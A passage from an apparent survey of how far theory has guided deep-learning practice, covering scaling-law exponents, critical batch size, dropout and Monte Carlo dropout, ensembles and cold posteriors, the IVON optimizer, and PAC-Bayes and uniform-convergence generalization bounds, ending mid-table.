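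Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the exponent $4/d$ by training networks to imitate other networks, which let them control $d$. Text is a harder test of the prediction. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076, which would require $d$ to be about 53, while the 0.34 measured by Hoffmann and colleagues would require about 12. Much of the difference arises because only Hoffmann and colleagues' formula subtracts the unavoidable loss $E$, so anyone explaining the exponent must first specify which formula they mean.

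Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A network with room for $n$ skills fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is about $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Each skill also needs some minimum number of examples, so $D$ tokens are enough to learn about $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ skills. The loss therefore falls with data as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$.

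Both predictions held on artificial tasks whose frequencies the researchers had set. In language models, they looked for skills by grouping predictions with similar gradients, but nobody has an independent way to count skills. The predicted relation between the two exponents is easier to check, but it fits only roughly. A size exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. With the 2024 constants, the predicted data exponent is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37.

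Other theorists study models simple enough to solve exactly. Blake Bordelon and colleagues, and separately Elliot Paquette and colleagues, analysed linear regression on random features that stay fixed during training. In such models, if the importance of the $k$-th feature falls as $k^{-a}$, the size exponent is typically $a-1$. Bordelon's group found that training time and model size have different exponents, so the number of steps should grow faster than the model. Paquette's group mapped how the best split depends on the data and the task, and found a large region in which $N$ grows as $\sqrt C$, as Hoffmann and colleagues had measured. Simulations match the mathematics. But depending on their settings, these models can produce equal or unequal growth of model size and data, so their agreement with Chinchilla is weak evidence for them. They also lack feature learning, which was a limitation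 of the neural tangent kernel too.

### Crowded representations

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation that predicts how fast loss falls with model size. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap and interfere, an arrangement called superposition. When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in $m$ dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. If interference causes the loss, the part of the loss that depends on size should fall as $1/m$.

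Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a small network that compresses a list of features and reconstructs it. They controlled the amount of superposition by making weights shrink or grow during training. When only the most common features had their own directions, the exponent depended on how often each feature occurred. When all features shared the space, the exponent stayed near 1 for a wide range of frequencies.

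Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, and measured an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$. The Chinchilla results imply $0.88 \pm 0.06$. Both are close to 1, which is impressive because the predicted exponent was not fitted. But other mechanisms also give $1/m$, including the averaging of independent errors across $m$ units. Real models also get deeper as they get wider, so the researchers had to assume that the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate.

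In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solve a related model exactly. The model predicts each token from only the previous one, using random embeddings of limited width. Its loss depends on this width and on how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. Experiments on two text collections closely matched the predicted curves.

Several of these explanations derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law losses for networks trained on random walks through graphs, where the data have no evident power law. Power laws in the data are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

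### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate a scaling exponent for real text. It covers the case in which performance is limited by the amount of data, not by model size or compute.

Their argument starts from how far back in a text a model can learn to look. The correlation between two tokens $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula). In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlation is about $D^{-1/2}$. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of

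$$n^* \approx D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the reducible part of the loss falls as

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \approx D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the measured values are $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which give an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the data should therefore reduce the excess loss by 12%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the measured values are 0.265 and 0.94, which give an exponent of 0.141. Models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA, trained from scratch on different amounts of the same text, agreed with these predictions within the margins of error. The theory also correctly predicted how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths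 so that they coincide.

The prediction has no constant fitted to the learning curve, but it does require trained networks. Counting every long context in a text is impossible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of models trained on the largest samples. Several architectures gave about the same value, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The experiments covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models use contexts of more than 100,000. Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress toward predicting exponents.

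None of these explanations seems to have changed how developers train large models. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition and point to nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weight vectors at a fixed length, but nGPT predates their theory. They also suggest that weight decay works against superposition, but many developers rely on weight decay to stabilize training and help learning rates transfer.

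Theory came closest to steering these decisions in the choice of training data. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues calculated, for a simple solvable network, that discarding the right examples could make error fall faster than a power law as the dataset grew. In their theory, it was best to keep the hardest examples when data was plentiful and the easiest when it was scarce, and experiments on image classifiers supported this. Developers of language models filter their data heavily, but mostly by quality, which didn't require this theory.

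The split of compute between model size and data doesn't fit neatly under any of the four verdicts. Developers adopted it from measurements, and no theory yet accounts for both of its exponents in real language models, so it is too early to call it even "explained afterward".

### How large should a batch be?

After fixing the model size $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$, a developer still has to choose the batch size, the number of tokens processed in each step. Larger batches let more machines work in parallel and finish training sooner, but beyond some size, adding examples barely reduces the number of steps needed. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI derived an estimate of that size from a short calculation.

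Let $G$ be the true gradient, $H$ the Hessian of the loss, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradient from one example. Averaging over $B$ examples divides the noise covariance by $B$. To second order, a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on average by

$$\eta\,|G|^2 - \tfrac12\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

With the best $\eta$ for each batch size, the improvement per step is

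$$\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the improvement with no noise at all. The quantity $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale. If the curvature is the same in every direction, it simplifies to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$, the noise in one example's gradient relative to the true gradient, which a developer can measure during training.

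When $B$ equals the noise scale, each step makes half the greatest possible progress. This is the critical batch size. If $S$ is the number of steps and $M$ the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, the same reasoning gives

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{M}{M_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
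| A quarter of critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Four times critical | 1.25 | 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues found that this relation held for transformers and that the noise scale roughly matched the critical batch size they measured directly. In their experiments, the critical batch size depended on the loss, not directly on the number of weights, and doubled each time the loss fell by 13%. For their largest models, it reached one to two million tokens by the end of training. OpenAI then used the noise scale to help choose the batch size for GPT-3, which was 3.2 million tokens for the largest version.

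The calculation assumes plain gradient descent with an ideal learning rate at every step, and the simplified formula also assumes equal curvature in every direction. Language-model training satisfies none of these conditions. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, therefore replaces the noise scale with direct measurements of the critical batch size at several points in training. The critical batch size grew during training, and did so similarly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Based on this finding, the team trained its 1-billion-weight model with small batches at first and larger ones later, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

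Hanlin Zhang and colleagues also corrected the 2020 finding, showing in 2024 that the critical batch size depends mainly on the total number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses their fitted rule, $B = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$, and reduces the result by 20% to be safe. For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the rule gives about 5.7 million tokens before that reduction, so OpenAI's choice was on the cautious side. Experiments can test the rule against the 2020 finding by training models of different sizes on the same number of tokens. A larger model reaches a lower loss, so it should need a larger batch according to Kaplan and colleagues, but the same batch according to Zhang's rule.

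GPT-3's batch size counts as "steered" because the derivation came first, gave a number OpenAI could measure, and correctly described the trade-off between steps and examples. The noise scale has proved less reliable as a measuring tool, and a developer who can do a few short test runs no longer needs it.

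## Using dropout and ensembles to regularize and to measure uncertainty

Batch sizes, optimizers and learning rates mostly affect how fast and how well a network fits its training data. Developers with little data have to worry more about overfitting, which widens the gap between training and test error. Dropout was the standard remedy for years, and it later became a test of whether Bayesian statistics can guide network design.

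### The original reasons for dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they showed the network a training example. At test time they kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights, so each unit contributed as much on average as it had during training.

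They gave two reasons for the method. The first is that a unit that cannot depend on any particular other unit has to learn something useful by itself, which prevents the "co-adaptation" of the paper's title. The second is that dropout trains a huge collection of smaller networks that share weights, since $n$ units allow $2^n$ combinations, and averaging the predictions of many different networks usually works better than using one network. With a single hidden layer and the usual output layer for classification, halving the weights gives exactly the geometric mean of all $2^n$ predictions, rescaled to sum to one. In deeper networks, halving the weights only approximates this mean.

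| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| News articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compared regularizers on handwritten digits to see where the improvement came from. Weight decay gave an error of 1.62%. Capping the length of each unit's incoming weights, which the group often combined with dropout, lowered the error to 1.35% without dropout, and adding dropout lowered it to 1.05%. Dropout made no difference with 500 training digits or fewer. As the training set grew, the benefit rose and then declined, because a network with enough data hardly overfits even without dropout.

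Their evidence for the co-adaptation explanation is weaker. They trained two small networks to reconstruct digits, one with dropout and one without. The units of the dropout network looked like detectors of edges and strokes, while the other network's units looked meaningless. The two networks reconstructed new digits about equally well, though, so the comparison shows that dropout changes the features but doesn't show that the change lowers the error.

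Dropout's effect can be calculated exactly for linear regression. If each input survives with probability $p$, minimizing the average loss over all the random deletions is the same as minimizing

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\|\Gamma w\|^2$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal table with the size of each input across the dataset. This is ridge regression, a much older method that penalizes large weights. The factor in front of the penalty is 1 for $p=0.5$ and 0.25 for $p=0.8$. No such formula exists for deep networks. None of these arguments fixed the dropout rate either. Hinton and colleagues settled on 0.5 because more extreme values tended to do worse.

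### Reading dropout as Bayesian inference

A Bayesian treats the weights $\theta$ as unknown quantities. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability given to each setting of the weights before seeing the data $\mathcal D$, and the posterior is the probability afterwards:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D) = \frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}$$

To predict, the Bayesian averages over every possible network, weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network. A variational approximation replaces the posterior with the closest member $q$ of some simple family of distributions. Measuring closeness by KL divergence leads to the objective

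$$-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term favours networks that fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. (PAC-Bayes bounds also weigh training error against a KL divergence, but they bound the test error and do not infer a posterior.)

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, chose a family in which a unit's outgoing weights equal a learned list $m$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. Drawing a network from $q$ then means switching off a random set of units. The first term becomes the ordinary loss under dropout, and the second is approximately weight decay on $m$. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore approximate Bayesian inference, even if the person training it didn't intend that.

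As an account of dropout itself, this came three years late. The inventors had already considered Bayesian averaging, but thought dropout fell short of it. Srivastava and colleagues called it the "gold standard" and pointed out that dropout weights all its networks equally, however well each one fits the data. *Bayesian Dropout* (2015) makes the same point, that a properly Bayesian version would learn which deletions to favour. On a small genetics dataset, Srivastava and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 440 bits (higher is better), a network with dropout 567, and a Bayesian neural network 623.

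The mathematics is also flawed. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, observe that $q$ puts some of its probability on weights of exactly zero, a set to which any smooth posterior gives no probability, so the KL divergence between the two is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had avoided this by blurring $q$ slightly. Hron and colleagues prove that this and similar repairs all lead to the same well-defined objective, which is no longer the KL divergence. They still consider the Bayesian reading "arguably successful" as a source of extensions.

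The best-known extension is Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time. The developer runs the same input through the network $T$ times with different random deletions and gets outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$. Their mean $\bar y$ is the prediction, and its uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the variance of the noise in the data. Suppose five passes give 3.1, 2.9, 3.4, 2.6 and 3.0, and the noise variance is 0.05. The mean is 3.0, the passes have a variance of 0.068, and the total of 0.118 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34.

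Srivastava and colleagues had already averaged random passes and found that about 50 of them matched the shortcut of scaling the weights. Gal and Ghahramani's new idea was to treat the spread among the passes as a measure of the network's uncertainty. In one demonstration, they slowly rotated an image of the digit 1. The network classified it as a 1, then a 5, then a 7, and the passes disagreed widely around the 5, which a single pass would not have shown.

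Their numerical evidence is less impressive than it looks. They reported that Monte Carlo dropout beat two specialized Bayesian methods on nine of ten regression datasets. For Boston house prices, its error was 2.97, against 3.01 for one rival and 4.32 for the other. The standard errors for dropout and the weaker rival were at least 0.19. But when they repeated the experiment with the dropout rate set to zero, the error was 3.07, so dropout accounted for very little of the lead over the weaker rival.

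### One mask for a whole sequence

The Bayesian reading also led to a recommendation for recurrent networks that nobody had derived from the older explanations. These networks read a text one word at a time. At every step, they apply the same weights to the current word and to their state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Dropout seemed to ruin the state. If each unit survives with probability 0.5 and the developer draws a new set of deletions (a mask) at every step, a value stored in one unit has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 steps. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals avoided the problem by applying dropout only to connections that don't run from one step to the next.

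Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, reasoned that in the Bayesian view, dropout's randomness is in the weights. A recurrent network uses the same weights throughout a text, so it should also use the same dropout mask throughout, which makes it safe to apply dropout to the state. They acknowledge that viewing dropout as an ensemble doesn't settle whether the mask should stay fixed. By the same Bayesian argument, dropout on the word embeddings should delete a word everywhere in a passage or nowhere, so "the dog and the cat" can lose both copies of "the" but not just one.

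They tested this on the Penn Treebank, a small text collection of about 890,000 words, using a modified version of Zaremba and colleagues' network. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word.

| Method | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, early stopping | 121.7 | 127.4 |
| Zaremba and colleagues | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| One mask per sequence | 79.7 | 75.0 |
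| One mask per sequence, averaging 1,000 random passes | 78.6 | 73.4 |

(The last row uses a slightly different arrangement of the weights from the row above it.) The result was a record, but the experiment changed several things at once. Besides holding the mask fixed, Gal and Ghahramani added dropout to the embeddings, retuned the dropout rates, and used weight decay, which the earlier network did not use. Embedding dropout alone can have a large effect. When they added it to a competing method in the large network, perplexity fell from 118.7 to 86.0.

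Language modellers took up the idea quickly. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, reached a perplexity of 57.3 using dropout with fixed masks on the inputs and outputs, together with embedding dropout. In the recurrent connections they dropped individual weights instead of units, once per pass, which has a similar effect and let them keep using fast standard software. Perplexity rose to 68.9 without weight dropping and to 62.7 without embedding dropout. Recurrent connections needed regularizing, as Gal and Ghahramani had argued against the common opinion.

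*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) found little difference in practice between fixed and changing masks in LSTMs, the usual kind of recurrent network, and showed that a very similar derivation permits changing masks. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (Semeniuta and colleagues, 2016) reported that its own form of recurrent dropout beat the fixed mask in almost all cases. The derivation came first and pointed to one design, which worked, but keeping the mask fixed was probably not essential. The fixed mask therefore counts as "prompted".

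Melis and colleagues also offer a rival account of dropout that doesn't use a posterior. The dropout loss bounds the losses of a family of models, and the bound is tightest for the ordinary network with dropout turned off. As they lowered the dropout rate after training, the training loss fell steadily from 2.878 to 2.731. On this view, dropout trains one ordinary network under a constraint, and the random passes are unnecessary. This view doesn't by itself explain why averaging passes lowered Gal and Ghahramani's test perplexity.

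### Spread that ignores the amount of data

Ian Osband raised a more damaging objection in 2016. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the weights shrinks as data accumulate, but the spread of the random passes may not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed.

A very simple network shows the problem. Let it estimate one constant from noisy measurements by adding up $K$ units, each with weight $w$ and each surviving with probability $p$. If the measurements average $c$, the expected loss under dropout is, apart from the noise,

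$$(pKw - c)^2 + p(1-p)K w^2$$

which is smallest at $w = c/(pK + 1 - p)$. With 100 units, $p = 0.5$ and $c = 10$, this gives $w \approx 0.198$. The random passes then have a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The number of measurements appears nowhere in the calculation. If each measurement has a noise of 1, the correct uncertainty is about 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.001 after a million, but dropout still gives 0.99. The spread depends on the size of the answer instead, so if the measurements happened to average 0.1, the network would look almost certain after two of them.

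One reply is that the developer should tune the dropout rate along with everything else. Gal and Ghahramani used rates as low as 0.005 in their regression tests. In the example, getting the right spread requires a rate of about 1% after 100 measurements and about one in a million after a million. Melis and colleagues note that finding the rate by trial takes a lot of computation, and they point to concrete dropout, which Yarin Gal, Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall proposed in 2017. It adjusts the rate by gradient descent and adds a term to the loss that favours a high rate when data are scarce and has less influence as data accumulate. This answers Osband's objection in principle, but it implies that ordinary dropout, with the rate that gives the best accuracy, does not measure uncertainty about the weights. Monte Carlo dropout therefore also belongs in the "prompted" category.

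### Dropout in language-model pretraining

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining. The rate was 0.5 in 2012 and 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and the developers of LLaMA reported no dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this choice in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* by training BERT and two other language models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, at several dropout rates. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did best on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which other researchers had recommended, also made performance worse.

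A network trained in a single pass through a very large text collection seldom sees the same passage twice, so it has little opportunity to overfit. Srivastava and colleagues had seen the benefit of dropout decline for the same reason in 2014. Concrete dropout would also push the dropout rate toward zero with this much data, but nothing suggests that developers stopped using dropout because of a Bayesian argument. Liu and colleagues still used dropout for fine-tuning, where the model trains on a small dataset for several passes.

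### Ensembles without Bayes

In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed a simpler way to measure uncertainty, as an alternative to Bayesian methods. The developer trains several networks, typically five, on the same data with different random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. The networks agree on familiar inputs, but on an unfamiliar one, three might give a class 99% while the other two give it 1%. The average is then about 60%, which shows the user that the prediction is uncertain. Averaging several networks was an old technique for improving accuracy, and they showed that it also gives uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian methods, including Monte Carlo dropout. Using five networks takes five times the computation of using one.

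Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues ran the most influential comparison in 2019. They trained image, text and advertising models with each of several methods, then tested them on data that differed from the training data, such as photographs with five increasing levels of blur or noise. They checked whether the models were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. Every method got worse as the shift grew. Ensembles did best on most measures, and a handful of networks was enough. Rescaling a single network's confidence using held-out data gave good calibration on ordinary test data but failed under the shift. Variational inference did well on small image datasets but was hard to get working on larger ones.

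Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov replied in 2020 that ensembles are Bayesian after all. A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, which for a neural network has many separate regions of good weights. Networks trained from different random starts usually end up in different regions and make different mistakes. A variational approximation usually covers only one region, so its samples make similar predictions and add little to the average. Five well-separated networks can therefore come closer to the full average than a thousand samples from one region. Wilson and Izmailov proposed fitting a Gaussian distribution around each member of the ensemble and sampling from all the Gaussians. This beat plain ensembles on corrupted images for the same number of training runs.

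The Bayesian explanation of ensembles came after the method and fits it only loosely. Nothing in ordinary training makes the networks land in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so their average does not converge to the Bayesian one as more are added. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer also point out, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that ensembles and related methods have no source of uncertainty other than the observed data, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to decide what to explore next. They add a different fixed, random network to each member of the ensemble, so that the members' predictions continue to differ where there are no data.

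### Is the exact posterior any good?

If ensembles work because they approximate the Bayesian average, a better approximation should work better. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that it often does the opposite. They drew networks from a modified posterior

$$p_T(\theta) \propto p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Setting $T=1$ gives the true posterior, and lower values concentrate on the best-fitting networks. If one network is four times as probable as another at $T=1$, it is about a million times as probable at $T=0.1$. For an image classifier and a model that rated film reviews, the true posterior predicted worse than a single network from ordinary training, and "cold" posteriors with $T$ well below 1 predicted best. No Bayesian principle recommends a cold posterior, so either the prior or the model of the data was wrong, or the sampling was.

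Laurence Aitchison argued that cooling helps because it corrects for an error in the model of the data. The makers of datasets like CIFAR-10 keep only images with clear labels, so each label is stronger evidence than the standard formula assumes.

Izmailov and colleagues addressed the sampling in 2021 by using 512 of Google's AI chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes much closer to the true posterior than any method practical for developers. On CIFAR-10, the resulting average reached about 90% accuracy, against about 88% for an ensemble and 83% for a single network. They found little sign that cooling helped, and traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping training images), which has no clear place in the formula for the posterior. The effect largely disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Developers use augmentation,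 however, because it improves accuracy more than Bayesian averaging does.

In the same runs, the nearly exact posterior did worse on corrupted images than an ensemble, and often worse than a single ordinary network. A follow-up paper by Izmailov and colleagues explains why. In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the training data don't constrain the weights attached to them. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks those weights to zero. Under the posterior, they stay as random as they were under the prior, so when noise makes a corner pixel nonzero at test time, they pass that noise into the network. The group then designed a prior that gives such weights less freedom, which improved robustness.

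This weakens the Bayesian explanation of ensembles for shifted data, where ensembles were most useful. With the usual priors, the posterior average does badly on such data, so resembling it can't explain the ensembles' lead there, though it could explain their good accuracy on familiar data.

### Variational optimizers for large models

Exact sampling is out of the question for a language model, but variational methods have become much cheaper. According to *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025), researchers used to minimize the variational objective with ordinary optimizers, got poor results, and concluded that the objective itself was inferior. In 2024 Yuesong Shen and colleagues introduced IVON, an optimizer derived for that objective. It keeps a Gaussian distribution for every weight, with mean $m$ and variance

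$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}$$

Here $h$ is a running estimate of the loss's curvature for that weight, $\delta$ is the weight decay, and $\lambda$ is the effective sample size. At each step IVON draws random weights from these distributions, computes the gradient there, and divides its update to $m$ by $h+\delta$. Adam similarly divides by the typical size of the gradient, so the two need about the same amount of computation. But IVON's divisor also measures how uncertain each weight is. With $\lambda$ at one million and $h+\delta$ at 0.01, a weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of training examples gives the standard Bayesian objective, and a larger value works much like a cold posterior.

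Shen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 773 million weights using IVON and got a slightly lower perplexity than with AdamW. Since then, most work has been on models that others had already pretrained. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) replaces AdamW with IVON in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additional matrices, and *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applies IVON to models that answer questions about sound. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses the noise in the weights for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model has to try varied solutions, and lowering $\lambda$ makes the weights noisier and the attempts more diverse.

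However, *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with only 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. The search had settled on a very high learning rate of 0.6, and a result from such a small network is weak evidence about language models, where IVON has trained stably.

IVON is the best candidate in Bayesian deep learning for a case where theory steered design, because its update follows from the variational objective and no one found it first by experiment. But better accuracy alone doesn't confirm the derivation, since adding noise to the weights during training can improve generalization for reasons that don't involve a posterior. Developers also don't seem to have pretrained any widely used language model with IVON, although they have with Muon.

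## Bounding generalization error and training for flat minima

IVON's objective adds a KL divergence to the training loss. In 1999 David McAllester combined similar quantities to prove a generalization bound, which is a limit on how badly a trained model can do on new data. Learning theorists spent decades deriving such bounds, hoping to explain why a model generalizes and therefore what a developer should control during training.

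### McAllester's bound

Let $P$ be a probability distribution over the weights, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let $Q$ be any distribution chosen afterwards, usually a cloud of networks around the trained one. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{test error}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

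The left side is the average error, on new data, of networks drawn at random from $Q$. The first term on the right is their average error on the training data. The KL divergence measures how far the data have moved $Q$ from $P$. A larger divergence raises the bound, but this effect shrinks as $n$ grows. $\delta$ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set.

With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\ln(n/\delta)$ is about 14, which is too small to matter much. A KL divergence of 5,000 adds $\sqrt{5{,}014/119{,}998}$, or about 0.20, so a cloud with 3% training error has a test error of at most about 23%. A KL divergence of 1,000,000 adds about 2.9. Error rates can't exceed 1, so theorists call this bound vacuous. The penalty reaches 1 at a KL divergence of about 120,000, so a network with a million weights must average less than about 0.12 per weight to avoid a vacuous bound.

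Flat minima make the charge smaller. Suppose $P$ gives a weight the variance $\lambda$ around its starting value $w_0$, and $Q$ gives it the variance $s$ around its trained value $w$. If both are Gaussian, this weight adds

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda} - 1 + \ln\frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

to the KL divergence. Pinning the weight down to a hundredth of its original variance costs 1.8 even if it never moves, and a million such weights make the bound vacuous. Where the loss is flat, $Q$ can leave the weights blurred without raising the training error. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had made a similar argument in the 1990s, observing that the weights at a flat minimum take fewer digits to write down.

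### Random labels

Older bounds measured the capacity of the whole family of networks a developer might train. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the family can fit labels chosen by coin flips. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) more or less measured Rademacher complexity. They trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With no explicit regularization, both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On the test set, the network trained on true labels reached 85.75%, and the one trained on random labels reached 9.78%, which is chance. On ImageNet, a larger network memorized 95% of more than a million random labels.

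A bound that depends only on the architecture is the same for both CIFAR-10 runs. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large and cannot explain why the gap with true labels is only 14 points. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, have the same defect because they also ignore the labels.

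Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that regularization limits the network's capacity. When they trained the network on true labels, adding random cropping and weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so regularization helped but was not the reason the network generalized.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the data or on the particular weights that training finds. It also leaves the puzzle unsolved. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes only that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not have a simple class of models. Zhang and colleagues considered whether gradient descent favours small weights, as it does in linear models. But when they preprocessed images of digits before fitting a linear model, the length of its weight vector rose from 220 to 390 while its test error halved.

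### Bounds that grow with the data

Theorists responded with bounds that depended on the size of the trained weights or their distance from the starting point. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how two of these bounds changed with the number of training examples, $n$. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training set with a fixed margin. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights kept growing. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

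They then argued that the underlying technique, uniform convergence, can fail however it is applied. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every network in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter used the smallest possible set, only the networks that training produces. In one example, the data lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The trained network did this well. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the moved points wrong.

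The altered dataset is as typical a sample as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover it too. The network misclassifies every point in that dataset despite its tiny test error, and a bound that allows for such a gap is almost vacuous. The network's boundary between the spheres is simple overall but has small dents around the training points, which ruin the bound without affecting predictions on new data.

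Nagarajan and Kolter prove their result for constructed examples, though for the sphere network the evidence is partly experimental. They only conjecture that networks trained on real data behave the same way. The result covers bounds that limit the generalization gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and they extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds in their examples. It doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay, or that useful bounds exist for a modified network, such as one with noise added to its weights.

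### The first informative bounds

By then, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) had already computed an informative bound of that kind in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. They centred a Gaussian $Q$ on the trained weights, then used gradient descent to minimize the bound by adjusting $Q$'s centre and the variance of every weight. They centred $P$ on the random starting weights, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data.

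| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
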